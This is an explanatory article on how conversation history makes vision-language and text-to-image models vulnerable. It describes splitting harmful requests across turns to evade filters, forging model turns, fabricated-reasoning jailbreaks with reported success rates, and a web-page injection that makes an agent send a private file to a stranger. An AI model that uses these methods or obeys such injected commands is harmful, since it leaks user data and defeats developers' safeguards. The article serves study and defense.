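# Conversation history as a security risk in vision-language and text-to-image models

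## What a chat model receives with each new message

Conversation history is the record of earlier messages that chat software sends to an AI model with each new one. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude see one continuous conversation, but the software has to resend the history every time because the model keeps nothing from one message to the next. The model treats the history as an accurate record of what happened, so anyone who can write into it can change what the model does next.

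Much of the research on this weakness concerns models that handle only text. The same weakness exists in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and in text-to-image systems, where an image generator works behind a chat interface that has its own filters and its own way of carrying earlier turns forward. (A turn is one message, from the user or from the model.)

A language model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests. This is because it produces text by taking in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting the next token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Training fixed the model's internal numbers, and chatting does not change them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a study of text-only chat models, explains that the model processes each request in a long dialogue separately and reads the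 earlier exchange as part of its input. Providers cache the computation for opening text they have already processed, so long conversations take less computation, but the cache only holds the result of reading that text and gives the model no memory beyond it.

### Three requests for a bicycle

The model receives the conversation history as a message list, whose ordered entries each have a role and content. The role labels the message's source. "User" marks the person's messages, "model" marks the replies (many companies write "assistant" instead), "system" marks instructions from whoever built the application, and "tool" marks results from a program the model has called, such as a web search. In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) write the list as H = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where each entry cᵢ pairs a role rᵢ with parts pᵢ, and a part can hold text or an image.

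Suppose a person asks an image-making chat model for a picture of a red bicycle, then asks for it in blue, then asks for a basket. The pattern for such a list appears in Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the developer guide to the image models in the company's Gemini family. Google's example has the user ask for an infographic about photosynthesis and then for a Spanish version, and the second request contains three entries: the user's original text, a model entry holding the finished picture, and the user's new text. Applied to the bicycle, the pattern gives these lists:

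| Request | Entries in the message list, in order | Pictures sent |
|---|---|---|
| First | user (text: wants a red bicycle) | 0 |
| Second | user (text: wants a red bicycle); model (image: red bicycle); user (text: wants it blue) | 1 |
| Third | user (text: wants a red bicycle); model (image: red bicycle); user (text: wants it blue); model (image: blue bicycle); user (text: wants a basket) | 2 |

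The newest message in the third request doesn't mention a bicycle or a colour, so the model gets both from the earlier entries in the list. If someone had changed the blue bicycle in those entries to a green tricycle before the request went out, the model would most likely have put the basket on the tricycle, because it has no other copy of the conversation to compare them with.

The lists also grow quickly. Request number n carries n − 1 earlier pictures, so a conversation of n requests sends n(n − 1)/2 pictures in all, which is 3 for the bicycle conversation and 45 for one of ten requests. Each picture can add many tokens. In the examples in Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, a two-word greeting counts as 12 input tokens, and one picture with a six-word question counts as 1,030. This token use is one reason for an image system to carry a summary or a few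 retrieved turns instead of the full record.

In OpenAI's system, a general chat model instead calls a separate image model as a tool, and the picture is recorded as the result of that call. The chat model rewrites the user's request before passing it on, and the rewritten version is recorded with the picture. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten version adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". So even a record that no one has tampered with can contain a description the user never typed. To edit the picture later, the developer can refer to it by an identifier.

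### How the list becomes one sequence

A model cannot take in a list of labelled entries directly, so the software first converts the list into a single sequence of tokens. It does this with a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, stresses that a chat model continues a sequence, like any other language model of its type. Training on conversations in one particular format teaches it to produce a reply at the right place.

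Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes one current format, used by a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Flattened into that format, the third bicycle request begins with a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the text asking for a red bicycle and a marker that closes the turn. The model's turn comes next, with the word "model" and a placeholder for the red picture between the same two markers. The request for blue, the blue picture and the request for a basket follow in the same way. The template ends with another opening marker and the word "model", and the model replies by predicting what comes next.

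Without that unfinished ending, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The fuller Chinese edition of the Gemma guide, Google's *Gemma 4 提示格式*, explains that after the text is converted to tokens, the model replaces each picture placeholder with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the picture's content. The words and pictures then form one sequence in the order of the conversation.

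The markers that label roles differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, and their markers have almost nothing in common. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. A role is therefore a convention that a model learned in training, and it appears in the sequence as a few tokens next to the text they label.

Nothing in this conversion checks whether an entry is genuine. Hugging Face's *Multimodal templates* reproduces the template of Llama 3.2 Vision, a vision-language model from Meta. For each entry, the template writes an opening marker, copies the role exactly as the list gives it, writes out the text, puts an image marker wherever the entry has an image, and closes the turn. Any sentence that the list attributes to the model is therefore attributed to the model in the sequence too. Wei and colleagues trace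 the underlying problem to the fact that the history comes from the server and the new message comes from the user, yet both end up in one input with no separation that the model's architecture enforces.

### Where the record stays between messages

Something has to store the conversation history between messages. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined how 17 plugins that add text chatbots to websites do this. The study found these plugins on more than 10,000 sites, many of them belonging to small businesses. Three plugins hold a connection open for the length of the conversation and attach the history to it. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which are stateless, so they need to store the history separately. They keep it on a server belonging to the website or the plugin company, in the model provider's own storage, or in the visitor's browser. Eight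 of the 17 plugins use the browser, which then uploads all or part of the history with every message.

In the bicycle example, if the browser stores the conversation, the web page holds the list and sends all five entries when the user asks for a basket. A program on the user's computer can do the same. If the application's server holds the record, the browser sends only the new sentence, and the server looks up the four earlier entries and adds the new sentence to them. If the model provider holds the record, the server can forward the new sentence with an identifier, which the provider uses to find the earlier entries.

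In late 2026, all three large American providers let developers either resend the full list of messages with each request or continue a stored conversation, but their defaults differed. OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless" and shows developers how to resend the list. Developers can also continue from the identifier of the previous response or attach requests to a lasting conversation object. Google's *Interactions API*, generally available since June 2026, stores exchanges unless the developer turns storage off. Anthropic expects the full list with every request by default. Its alternative, message threads, entered beta on 2 November 2026, according to its *Release notes*.

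| Provider | Developer resends the full list | Provider holds the history | How long the provider holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Available | Available, through a previous response or a conversation object | Responses 30 days by default; items in a conversation object have no such limit |
| Google | Available | Default | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day on the free tier |
| Anthropic | Default | In beta | A thread expires 5 minutes after its last request; deletion follows within an hour of last use |

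Providers began storing conversation history fairly recently. VentureBeat dates the change to March 2025, when OpenAI introduced its Responses interface; before that, a developer building a complex application had to manage a growing list and send megabytes of history back and forth. The older method is still widely available. Google now calls its previous interface "legacy" but still fully supports it, and the developer in the infographic example uses that interface to send the three entries.

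The model receives much the same input when the provider stores the conversation history instead of the developer. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses even when the developer sends only an identifier. Google's server uses the identifier to fetch the history. Google warns that a conversation containing a generated picture cannot continue on a model that does not accept images, whether the developer or Google stores the history.

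Even when the provider stores a conversation, its model may not have written the entries. A developer who creates a stored conversation with OpenAI can start it with up to 20 items, and OpenAI's *Create a conversation* lists messages formatted as model output among the items it accepts.

### What a developer can write, and what a user can write

Wei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. With API access, a program sends requests directly to the provider's interface and supplies the conversation history itself. With chat-page access, a person types a message, and the operator's software adds the history and sends the request.

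A developer with API access can write every entry in the list, including the model's turns. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and gives an example of one written by a developer. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as showing the model a sample answer in the right style, shortening a long conversation, or carrying one over from another company's model. On many Claude models, the developer can also insert a system message partway through the list, and Anthropic gives it the same authority as the instructions at the top.

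Claude models up to version 4.5 accept a message list that ends with a message in the model's own role and continue that message, so a developer can write the first words of the reply. Later Claude models refuse such a request with an error. They still accept invented model turns earlier in the list, although Anthropic can reject a request, or drop the model's earlier reasoning from it, if someone has changed the accompanying messages since the model produced that reasoning.

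The user of a chat page controls far less of the conversation than a developer does. In the case that Wei and colleagues study, the user can only submit the next message and cannot edit earlier ones. In the bicycle example, the user controls the sentence about the basket, while a developer could also rewrite the request for blue, replace either picture, or add a model turn containing a promise the model never made.

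This difference can disappear depending on how the application stores its record. If a website's chatbot keeps the history in the browser, the visitor's own computer sends the list of messages and can change it first. Unless the server checks what arrives, the visitor has much of a developer's control over the history. Being a developer is also little evidence that someone is trustworthy, since the large providers sell API access to the public.

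### Who might attack, and how researchers count success

These arrangements allow three kinds of attacker. The first is a user who wants output that the provider has forbidden, and who may have API access or only a chat page. The second is an outsider who takes no part in the conversation but supplies something that ends up in it, such as a web page, a customer review or a photograph. The third is someone who can alter stored records, for example by breaking into the application's database or through malicious software on the user's device. This attacker could replace the blue bicycle with another picture while the user is away. The longer a conversation is stored, the longer such a change can affect replies, so the retention periods in the table above matter for security as well as privacy. One person can fill two of these roles, since a user whose browser holds the record can also alter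 it.

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get output the model is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model follows untrusted text or images as if they carried authority. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak sets a user against the model's provider. Prompt injection adds the developer of an application, whose instructions the attacker wants to override. The attacker may be the application's user (direct injection) or an outside source of content (indirect injection). The output of a prompt injection need not be harmful in itself. For example, a shop's chatbot that writes computer code for a stranger does nothing dangerous, but the developer is paying for work the chatbot was not meant to do.

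Kaya and colleagues manually checked randomly chosen online shops with these chatbots and found that about 13% had exposed the chatbot to third-party content, such as product reviews. Those chatbots work with text. An application that accepts pictures from strangers also lets outsiders supply images.

Researchers usually report an attack's effect as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Studies define that outcome differently. Wei and colleagues count answers that a model should have refused, while Kaya and colleagues also count a chatbot's willingness to take on unrelated tasks, so the same rate in both studies would describe different events. The rate also depends on whether a study counts tries or requests. An attack that works on one try in ten has a success rate of 10% if the study counts tries. If the study allows ten independent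 tries per request and counts the request as broken when any of them works, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

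## How image systems carry pictures and instructions between turns

A picture that a user uploads to a vision-language model normally stays in the message list for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user sends a photograph v with a first question q₁, and the model replies with a₁. When the user asks question number i, the model's context, meaning everything it can read when it produces its next output, is

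Cᵢ = (v, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

and the model produces aᵢ from all of it. The user uploads the photograph once, but the software supplies it again with every request, so it is an input to every answer. Someone who uploads a photograph of a bicycle and asks what make it is can ask ten questions later whether it would fit in a lift, and the model still has the photograph to work from.

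The photograph also affects later answers indirectly, through the earlier ones. If a₁ wrongly mentions a bell on the handlebars, that sentence stays in the context for every later answer, alongside the photograph that contradicts it. This persistence helps honest users, but it also lets a manipulated picture influence answers long after the upload.

Some text-to-image systems carry much less. They pass words about the earlier pictures to the image generator and leave the pictures themselves behind.

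### From request to finished picture

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, describe such a system with one formula:

I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

The steps run from the innermost bracket outwards. The table applies them to the third request in the bicycle conversation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Third bicycle request |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The user's requests so far, q₁ to qᵣ, where r is the current round | Red bicycle; make it blue; add a basket |
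| F_in | Input filter: a classifier that blocks unsafe text | Checks the request for a basket |
| Mem | Memory mechanism | Combines the three requests into one input |
| M | Image generator | Draws a picture from that input |
| F_out | Output filter: a classifier that blocks unsafe pictures | Checks the new picture |
| I | The picture the user receives | A blue bicycle with a basket |

In practice, Zhao and colleagues explain that text filters usually inspect only the newest request, although the formula, read literally, passes all the requests through the input filter together. This is largely because some memory mechanisms combine the turns as numerical vectors, which a text filter cannot read. The filter therefore checks a request for a basket, while the generator receives a description of the whole bicycle. Only the output filter checks the combined result, and it has the picture but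 no record of the requests. An attacker can use this gap by dividing a harmful request over several turns.

The system also needs a rule for what enters the memory. Zhao and colleagues built a simulated system, VisionFlow, from a toolkit for chat applications and an open image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. VisionFlow stores a request only if both the text and the resulting picture pass their filters. If either fails, the system discards the request and tells the user it failed, and the user's next attempt starts from the same history.

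### Three kinds of memory

VisionFlow can run with any of three memory mechanisms used in industry, and each would handle the bicycle differently.

A buffer keeps every message with its role label and joins them into one prompt for the generator. By the third request, that prompt contains a bicycle, the colours red and blue, and a basket. Nothing marks "red" as out of date, so the generator might paint the basket red or mix the colours. Zhao and colleagues note that redundant text piles up as the conversation grows, and the relevant parts become harder to pick out.

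With summary memory, a language model condenses the conversation after each exchange, and the generator receives only the summary. Zhao and colleagues write the update as sⁿ = Σ(sⁿ⁻¹, pⁿ), where pⁿ is the newest request, sⁿ⁻¹ is the previous summary, and Σ stands for summarising, not for a sum. Over three turns, the summaries might be "a red bicycle", "a blue bicycle" and "a blue bicycle with a basket". The last summary is correct but omits the original colour, so if the user then asks for "the first colour again", the generator doesn't have that information. Because each summary builds on the previous one, a lost detail stays lost unless the user repeats it. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used this kind of memory.

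Retrieval memory turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. When a new request arrives, the system finds the closest earlier messages and passes them to the generator. This helps in a long conversation where most turns are unrelated to the current one. It could go wrong in the bicycle conversation, because a request for a basket is probably closer in meaning to "a red bicycle" than to "make it blue", which names no object. A system that fetched only the best match would then draw a red bicycle with a basket, because the correction would be stored but not passed to the generator.

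All three mechanisms also lose the appearance of the earlier picture. The generator gets a text prompt or a vector and draws a new bicycle, perhaps with a different frame or on a different street. VisionFlow reduces such differences by keeping the random seed, which sets the generator's starting noise, constant throughout a session. This keeps the style similar but gives the generator no information about which bicycle the user saw.

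### Models that take the earlier pictures as input

Newer systems can avoid this loss. A Nano Banana model takes in and produces both text and pictures, so it can start from the blue bicycle it drew and add a basket to it. Google recommends refining a picture through multi-turn conversation, but warns that the cheapest model in the family, Nano Banana 2 Lite, is not optimised for a sequence of edits. It lists better consistency across turns among the improvements in Nano Banana 2.1.

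Conversation history can also include data other than text and images. For Nano Banana Pro, Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* recommends that developers send back "thought signatures" with each new editing request. These signatures are data that preserves the context of the model's earlier reasoning.

OpenAI still has a chat model call a separate image model. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a version in which uploaded and generated pictures remain in the chat model's context, and the chat model decides whether to draw a new picture or edit an earlier one. A developer can force either choice, but a forced edit returns an error if the context contains no picture. The chat model rewrites requests, which resembles summary memory, but the image model can now use the earlier picture as well as the rewritten text.

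In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that only online chat services had memory mechanisms, because the programming interfaces for image models were stateless. That no longer holds, because OpenAI and Google now store conversations for developers, which gives programs access to image histories that once required a chat page.

Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs*, spell out what a single model that handles both text and pictures takes as input:

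Sₜ₊₁ = [T₁, Φ(I₁), …, Tₜ, Φ(Iₜ), Tₜ₊₁]

Here T₁ to Tₜ are the user's earlier instructions, I₁ to Iₜ are the pictures the model made in response, Tₜ₊₁ is the new instruction, and Φ converts a picture into tokens. The sequence has the same structure as the context of a vision-language model, with generated pictures in place of written answers.

The conversion Φ is imperfect. In Zhang and colleagues' system, it reduces each picture to 64 tokens, and a separate component turns tokens back into pixels. Converting every finished picture back into tokens for the next turn lets small errors accumulate, and faces gradually change. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by saving the model's original tokens in the history. The history is therefore closer to what the model generated than the picture on the user's screen is.

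### What a user gains from the history

Some edits need very little history. To add a basket to the blue bicycle, a model needs only the latest picture and the new instruction, and Zhang and colleagues express this shortcut as

p(Iₜ₊₁ | Tₜ₊₁, Hₜ) ≈ p(Iₜ₊₁ | Tₜ₊₁, Iₜ)

where Hₜ is the full history. In words, the likely next pictures are about the same whether the model has the whole conversation or just the last picture. The approximation fails when the user wants to undo the last two changes, or asks for a portrait of someone who appeared and received a name three turns ago.

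*ChatUMM* (2026), a project on tracking context in conversations that mix text and pictures, builds dialogues around requests that depend on earlier turns. One request, "Draw them together", combines subjects from the two preceding turns. Other dialogues put unrelated turns between a subject and the later request for it. For those, *ChatUMM* rewrites vague requests as explicit ones, so that an instruction to add a red hat also identifies the dog that should wear it.

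A model given the conversation history may still misuse it. Zhang and colleagues created 54,261 training conversations in which the last instruction refers back to an earlier picture. A comparison model without this training consistently failed to choose the right picture to edit. In another test, the conversation named two people in one picture and then requested a portrait of each by name. The comparison model ignored the picture and made up faces from the text near each name. Zhang and colleagues judged these multi-turn results mainly by looking at examples, so the results show that such failures occur but not how often.

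*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for more recent models. Its benchmark has 50 four-turn conversations for each of three uses of history. In the first, the user sets a rule for all later edits, such as using a silver material. In the second, later instructions refer to objects from earlier turns. In the third, the first instruction is explicit and the rest are brief, such as repeated requests to lengthen some flower stems a little more. A vision-language model scores each picture from 0 to 10. If a conversation falls below 6 for either instruction following or consistency, every later turn gets 0, so the averages reflect both how many conversations failed and how good the pictures that were not set to 0 were.

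The table shows average scores for following the instruction at the fourth turn. At the first turn, these models scored between 7.9 and 9.9.

| Model | Lasting rule | Reference to an earlier object | Brief instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.02 | 7.84 | 6.42 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 7.64 | 8.70 | 6.38 |
| GPT Image 2 | 7.82 | 8.42 | 7.72 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 8.68 | 7.30 | 6.72 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 8.20 | 8.24 | 7.48 |
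| BAGEL | 3.00 | 1.68 | 0.70 |

The top four are commercial models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and the other two are open. Commercial models could therefore use a short history fairly well, and most had more trouble with brief instructions, where the newest message contains the least information. The benchmark's model rankings correlated closely with human rankings (0.82 to 0.92 for instruction following). The tests did not include Nano Banana 2.1 or OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 models, which were available by autumn 2026.

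Chen and colleagues also ran 100 conversations of eight successive edits, in which each instruction depended mainly on the latest picture. Between the first and eighth edits, Nano Banana Pro's score for following instructions fell from 9.75 to 8.83, and its score for keeping the rest of the picture consistent fell from 9.79 to 7.51. GPT Image 2's scores fell from 9.02 to 7.11 for following instructions and from 8.72 to 5.81 for consistency. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open model that receives only the latest picture and instruction, ended with 6.87 for following instructions, while Seedream 5.0 Lite, which can use the full history, ended with 6.38. This suggests that editing ability can matter more than access to the full history when changes are made step by step.

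Passing pictures forward can also pass on their flaws. When Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 eight-step chains in which each output became the next input, Nano Banana 2's image-quality score dropped from 4.32 to 3.70 out of 5. On the 100 benchmark conversations, the same model's score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.20, so the amount of decay depends heavily on the set-up.

None of these comparisons varies how much history the same model receives. *WEAVE* (Chow, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this with an older set of models, giving them none, part or all of the history on 100 tasks involving 480 images. History helped most when the model had to answer in text. A Qwen vision-language model improved by 163%, although its score with the full history was still only 0.298 out of 1.

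The results for image generation were less encouraging. When given the complete history instead of a shorter one, the original Nano Banana went from 0.764 to 0.767, and Seedream 4.0 went from 0.765 to 0.746. Chow and colleagues interpret the first change as successful use of context, but a gain of 0.003 on 100 tasks is weak evidence for that. The open editor Qwen-Image-Edit got worse as the history grew, by 5.3% and then 8.6%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model could not take a sequence of pictures, so the researchers joined them into one image. BAGEL, which can accept a sequence, scored 10.3% lower when its pictures were joined in the same way.

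### What the history costs without an attacker

A model's own mistakes also enter the conversation history. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by testing vision-language models with and without access to their earlier answers.

In the study, an examiner, by default the language model GPT-4o, questions the model under test about an image over many turns. The examiner has a list of the objects in the image, their attributes and the relations between them. It invents a realistic situation for the questions, such as a visually impaired person looking for a restroom in a restaurant. Some questions concern visible things, and some follow up on an earlier answer. Others ask about a plausible object that is absent, or contain a false premise, such as asking what a man is eating his cake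 with when there is no man.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of history on five open models: InternVL2-8B, InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared sending each question with the dialogue so far to sending it alone. The table shows the average change across the five models when the dialogue was included.

| Measure | What it captures | Change with history |
|---|---|---|
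| MMHal | Severity of invented content, as rated by a language model and converted to a 0–100 scale | +11.7 points |
| VALOR faithfulness | Share of the objects mentioned that are really in the image | −5.6 points |
| Graph edit distance | Cost of the changes that would make a graph of the answers match a graph of the image | +31.7 |
| Object coverage | Share of the image's objects that the answers mention | −5.7 points |
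| VALOR coverage | A second measure of the same share | −6.8 points |

The models thus invented more details and described less of what was in the image. Li and colleagues attribute both changes to the way a model given the earlier dialogue tends to repeat and extend its own claims instead of describing new parts of the image. In the bicycle photograph, a model that had mentioned a bell might then give its colour and leave out the pannier behind the saddle.

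No single measure is strong evidence. Graph edit distance rises for omissions as well as inventions, so some of the 31.7 may come from the lower coverage. MMHal scores correlated only weakly with the number of hallucinations people marked, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.33 across four models. The faithfulness measure moved in the same direction and is easier to interpret because it counts only objects the model mentioned.

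The cause is somewhat uncertain because the examiner adapts to the answers it gets, so the two conditions may have contained different questions. A follow-up question can also be hard to interpret without the answer it refers to. The five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini elsewhere in the study but left them out of this comparison, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

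When the models had no history, about 21–25% of the objects they mentioned in each turn after the opening ones were not in the image. With history, the figure started near 26%, rose to 30–32% within the first third of the conversation and then levelled off at about 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the image may weaken as the dialogue gets longer, but the comparison does not test that explanation.

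Models invented content at the highest rate per turn when a question had a false premise. Wrong attributes, such as a wrong colour, accounted for 20% of the errors that human annotators marked, and they often appeared when a follow-up question led a model to change a correct description.

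## How models judge who wrote an earlier turn

Li and colleagues' models built on their own earlier answers, but anyone who can write to the message list can also insert answers the model never gave. How much this achieves depends on what leads a model to treat a turn as its own. Experiments suggest that wording and context often matter more than the role label.

### The asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis

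Duan and Qian describe an attack in which a forged model turn succeeds where the same words from a user would be refused. Their explanation, which they call asymmetric safety alignment, starts from how companies train chat models to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example conversations, many of which show a user asking for something harmful and the model declining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In both methods, the harmful material comes overwhelmingly from the user, while the model's turns in the examples are the approved ones.

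According to Duan and Qian, a model trained this way acquires one habit and lacks another. The habit it acquires is a high value of

P(refusal | role = user, content = harmful)

and the one it lacks is

P(self-correction | role = model, content = harmful and absent from the actual history)

The second expression is the probability that a model will correct or disown a harmful entry labeled as its own that it never produced. Duan and Qian compare the gap to source amnesia, in which a person remembers information but not where it came from, and to software that checks a password carefully at login and then accepts every later request in the session.

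Models lack the habit of checking who wrote an earlier turn, and it would be hard to teach in full because a stateless model cannot compare the turn with the actual conversation history. At best, it can learn to rely on clues, such as whether the turn resembles something it would write.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by putting the same harmful text in a user turn in one conversation and a model turn in another, keeping everything else identical, and comparing refusal rates. Equal rates would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A lower rate for the model turn would support it, but a moderation filter that reads only the user's messages would produce the same pattern even if the model treated both roles alike. So would a general tendency to continue any conversation in the direction it has already taken. To test whether safety training is responsible, researchers could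 train a copy of the model on conversations in which it denies having written forged turns, and see whether the gap in refusal rates shrinks.

Duan and Qian report none of these comparisons. They state in their abstract that the attack succeeded significantly more often than established methods on one Gemini 2.0 image model, but they show only a few sample pictures, with no success rates or baseline. Their "Discussion and Conclusion" section reads only "Work in progress". The hypothesis is a plausible argument about training, and the evidence for and against it comes from other researchers, who worked almost entirely with text.

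### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

The hypothesis assumes that a model recognises its own turns by their label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested that assumption in open models by building "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate which role a model has internally assigned to each token.

Such a classifier could succeed by recognising style alone if it were trained on ordinary conversations, because text usually sounds like the role it is labelled with. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using identical text under different labels. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped every passage in the markers for five roles, which gave 1,250 sequences. The roles were system, user, tool, the model's reply, and the private reasoning that many newer models write before replying. They then recorded the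 model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it reads, and trained the classifier to predict the role from them.

For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives P(role | hₜ), the probability of each role. The words were the same under every label, so the probe could learn only how the label affects the hidden states. Ye and colleagues also left out the markers and added filler text so that a token's position would not reveal its role.

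They first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran the conversation with the correct role labels, with no labels, and entirely inside a single user turn. The table shows how strongly the probes associated each kind of text with its original role.

| Text | Correct labels | No labels | Everything labelled "user" |
|---|---|---|---|
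| User's questions, scored as user text | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's replies, scored as replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The scores in the second column barely changed, but they should have fallen to chance if the hidden states depended mainly on labels. In the third column, where all the model's replies had the wrong label, those replies scored only 1% as user text.

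One conversation is a small sample, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own replies to the users' messages, so the probes measured how it represented its own writing. The researchers then labeled everything as tool output, as if it had come from a web page. The probes still scored the users' text 76–88% as user text and the models' own replies 85–98% as replies.

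For system messages, by contrast, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the sequence scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens into the sequence scored about 5%.

These results complicate the asymmetric alignment hypothesis. If wording outweighs the label, text that sounds like the model could pass as the model's under almost any label, and text that sounds like a user might gain little from a model label. The experiments cover text that sounds like the model, with replies placed under user and tool labels. A crude forgery instead puts a user's demand under the model's label. The asymmetric alignment hypothesis and the wording explanation predict different responses to such a forgery, so an experiment that varied label and style independently and counted refusals could distinguish between them.

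### From internal confusion to successful attacks

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Ye and colleagues also checked whether the scores were related to behaviour. They tested an attack that adds fabricated reasoning to a harmful request, using 313 requests and six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family. The models complied with 0–4% of the requests without the fabricated reasoning, but the average attack success rate was 61% when it was added.

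The researchers then had another model reword the fabricated reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's typical reasoning style. The success rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered little. Absurd justifications, such as one that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked in 60% of attempts, compared with 63% for more credible ones.

The probe scores changed in the same direction. In gpt-oss-20b, the fabricated text scored 79% as reasoning even though it arrived in the user's message, while the model's own reasoning scored 68%. After rewording, the fabricated text scored 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by this score. Attempts in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 90% of the time.

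A second experiment tested an attack by an outsider. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to a stranger. The researchers varied only the text around the command, and some versions presented it as a message from the user, either in plain words or by imitating a chat format. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed.

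The fall from 61% to 10% is the stronger evidence that style affects behaviour, because the researchers deliberately changed the style and kept the argument. But rewording can change more than the apparent author; for example, it may remove phrases that models associate with permission. The rise from 2% to 70% is a correlation in one fairly small model. Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as the cause of prompt injection, but they did not run the most convincing test, which would be to alter the internal role signal directly and observe the effect on the model's actions. They also could not probe the closed GPT-5 models, where the attack worked on 17–52% of requests.

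### Do models believe what they supposedly said?

Style may determine which text a model identifies as its own, but this doesn't show how much the model relies on that text. If models simply relied on their earlier turns, they should accept a false statement that appears in one of them. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* with three text models and ten well-established facts, including that 1 + 1 = 2 and that George Washington was the first US president.

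Each conversation had 15 exchanges. In the first four, the model answered questions about the fact truthfully. The researchers then introduced a falsehood in one of five ways and counted how many of the remaining 11 answers affirmed it or built on it. In one version, they replaced the model's fourth answer with the false claim, and the next user message reminded the model of having made it. In the other four, the history stayed truthful and the user's next message contained the falsehood, with a different source or justification in each version.

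| How the falsehood arrived | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier answer | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| As the result of a chain of reasoning | 3.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| As the finding of a paper cited by the user | 23.5% | 8.0% | 0% |
| As text resembling a verified, retrieved source | 68.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| As an explicit order to treat it as true | 94.0% | 84.2% | 0% |

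Each percentage covers 1,100 answers, so the 0.1% for Gemini represents a single answer. A model that accepted everything carrying its own label would have produced a very different first row. In the bottom four rows, the statement was always in the user's turn, yet Gemini's rate ranged from 3.6% to 94%. The statement's claimed source evidently mattered a great deal, which agrees with the role-probe finding that models respond to claims in a text about its origin.

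The first row nevertheless overstates how well models resist forged history, because the test contained contradictions that someone forging the whole history would not leave. The forged answer contradicted three truthful ones before it on the same subject. The user's reminder also wrongly placed the false claim in the model's "very first response". It was in the fourth, and a model that looked back would have found a correct first answer. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that a model could notice this mismatch.

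A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that the surrounding turns matter. GPT-5.4, a larger relative of GPT-5.4 Mini, never accepted the falsehood in a long conversation but got simple arithmetic wrong in a short one. Giovanny and colleagues gave it a history of only two turns that included a false claim, and told it to reply with the answer alone. For 1 + 1, the probability of the correct answer fell from nearly 100% to about 44% (a log probability of about 0 to −0.83), and the model answered "1". It still got the other four facts right, although the probability of the correct answer to a physics question fell from about 92% to as low as 56%.

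The 94% in the last row may reflect compliance rather than belief, and the study cannot tell which. That version explicitly orders the model to treat a false statement as true, so a model could follow the instruction without any change in what it would say otherwise. Without that version, Gemini's average adoption rate is 23.8% and GLM's is 8.0%. The 23.5% for a cited paper is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with some randomness in the models' word choice, Gemini rejected the cited-paper version every time, though the rerun covered only two of the ten facts.

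In 26.1% of the conversations where Gemini adopted a falsehood, it never returned to the truth. In 85.1% of those where it did, it later relapsed. By then the history contained answers in which the model itself had repeated the falsehood. These may have reinforced it, but the study did not test removing them.

### A forged fact and a forged agreement

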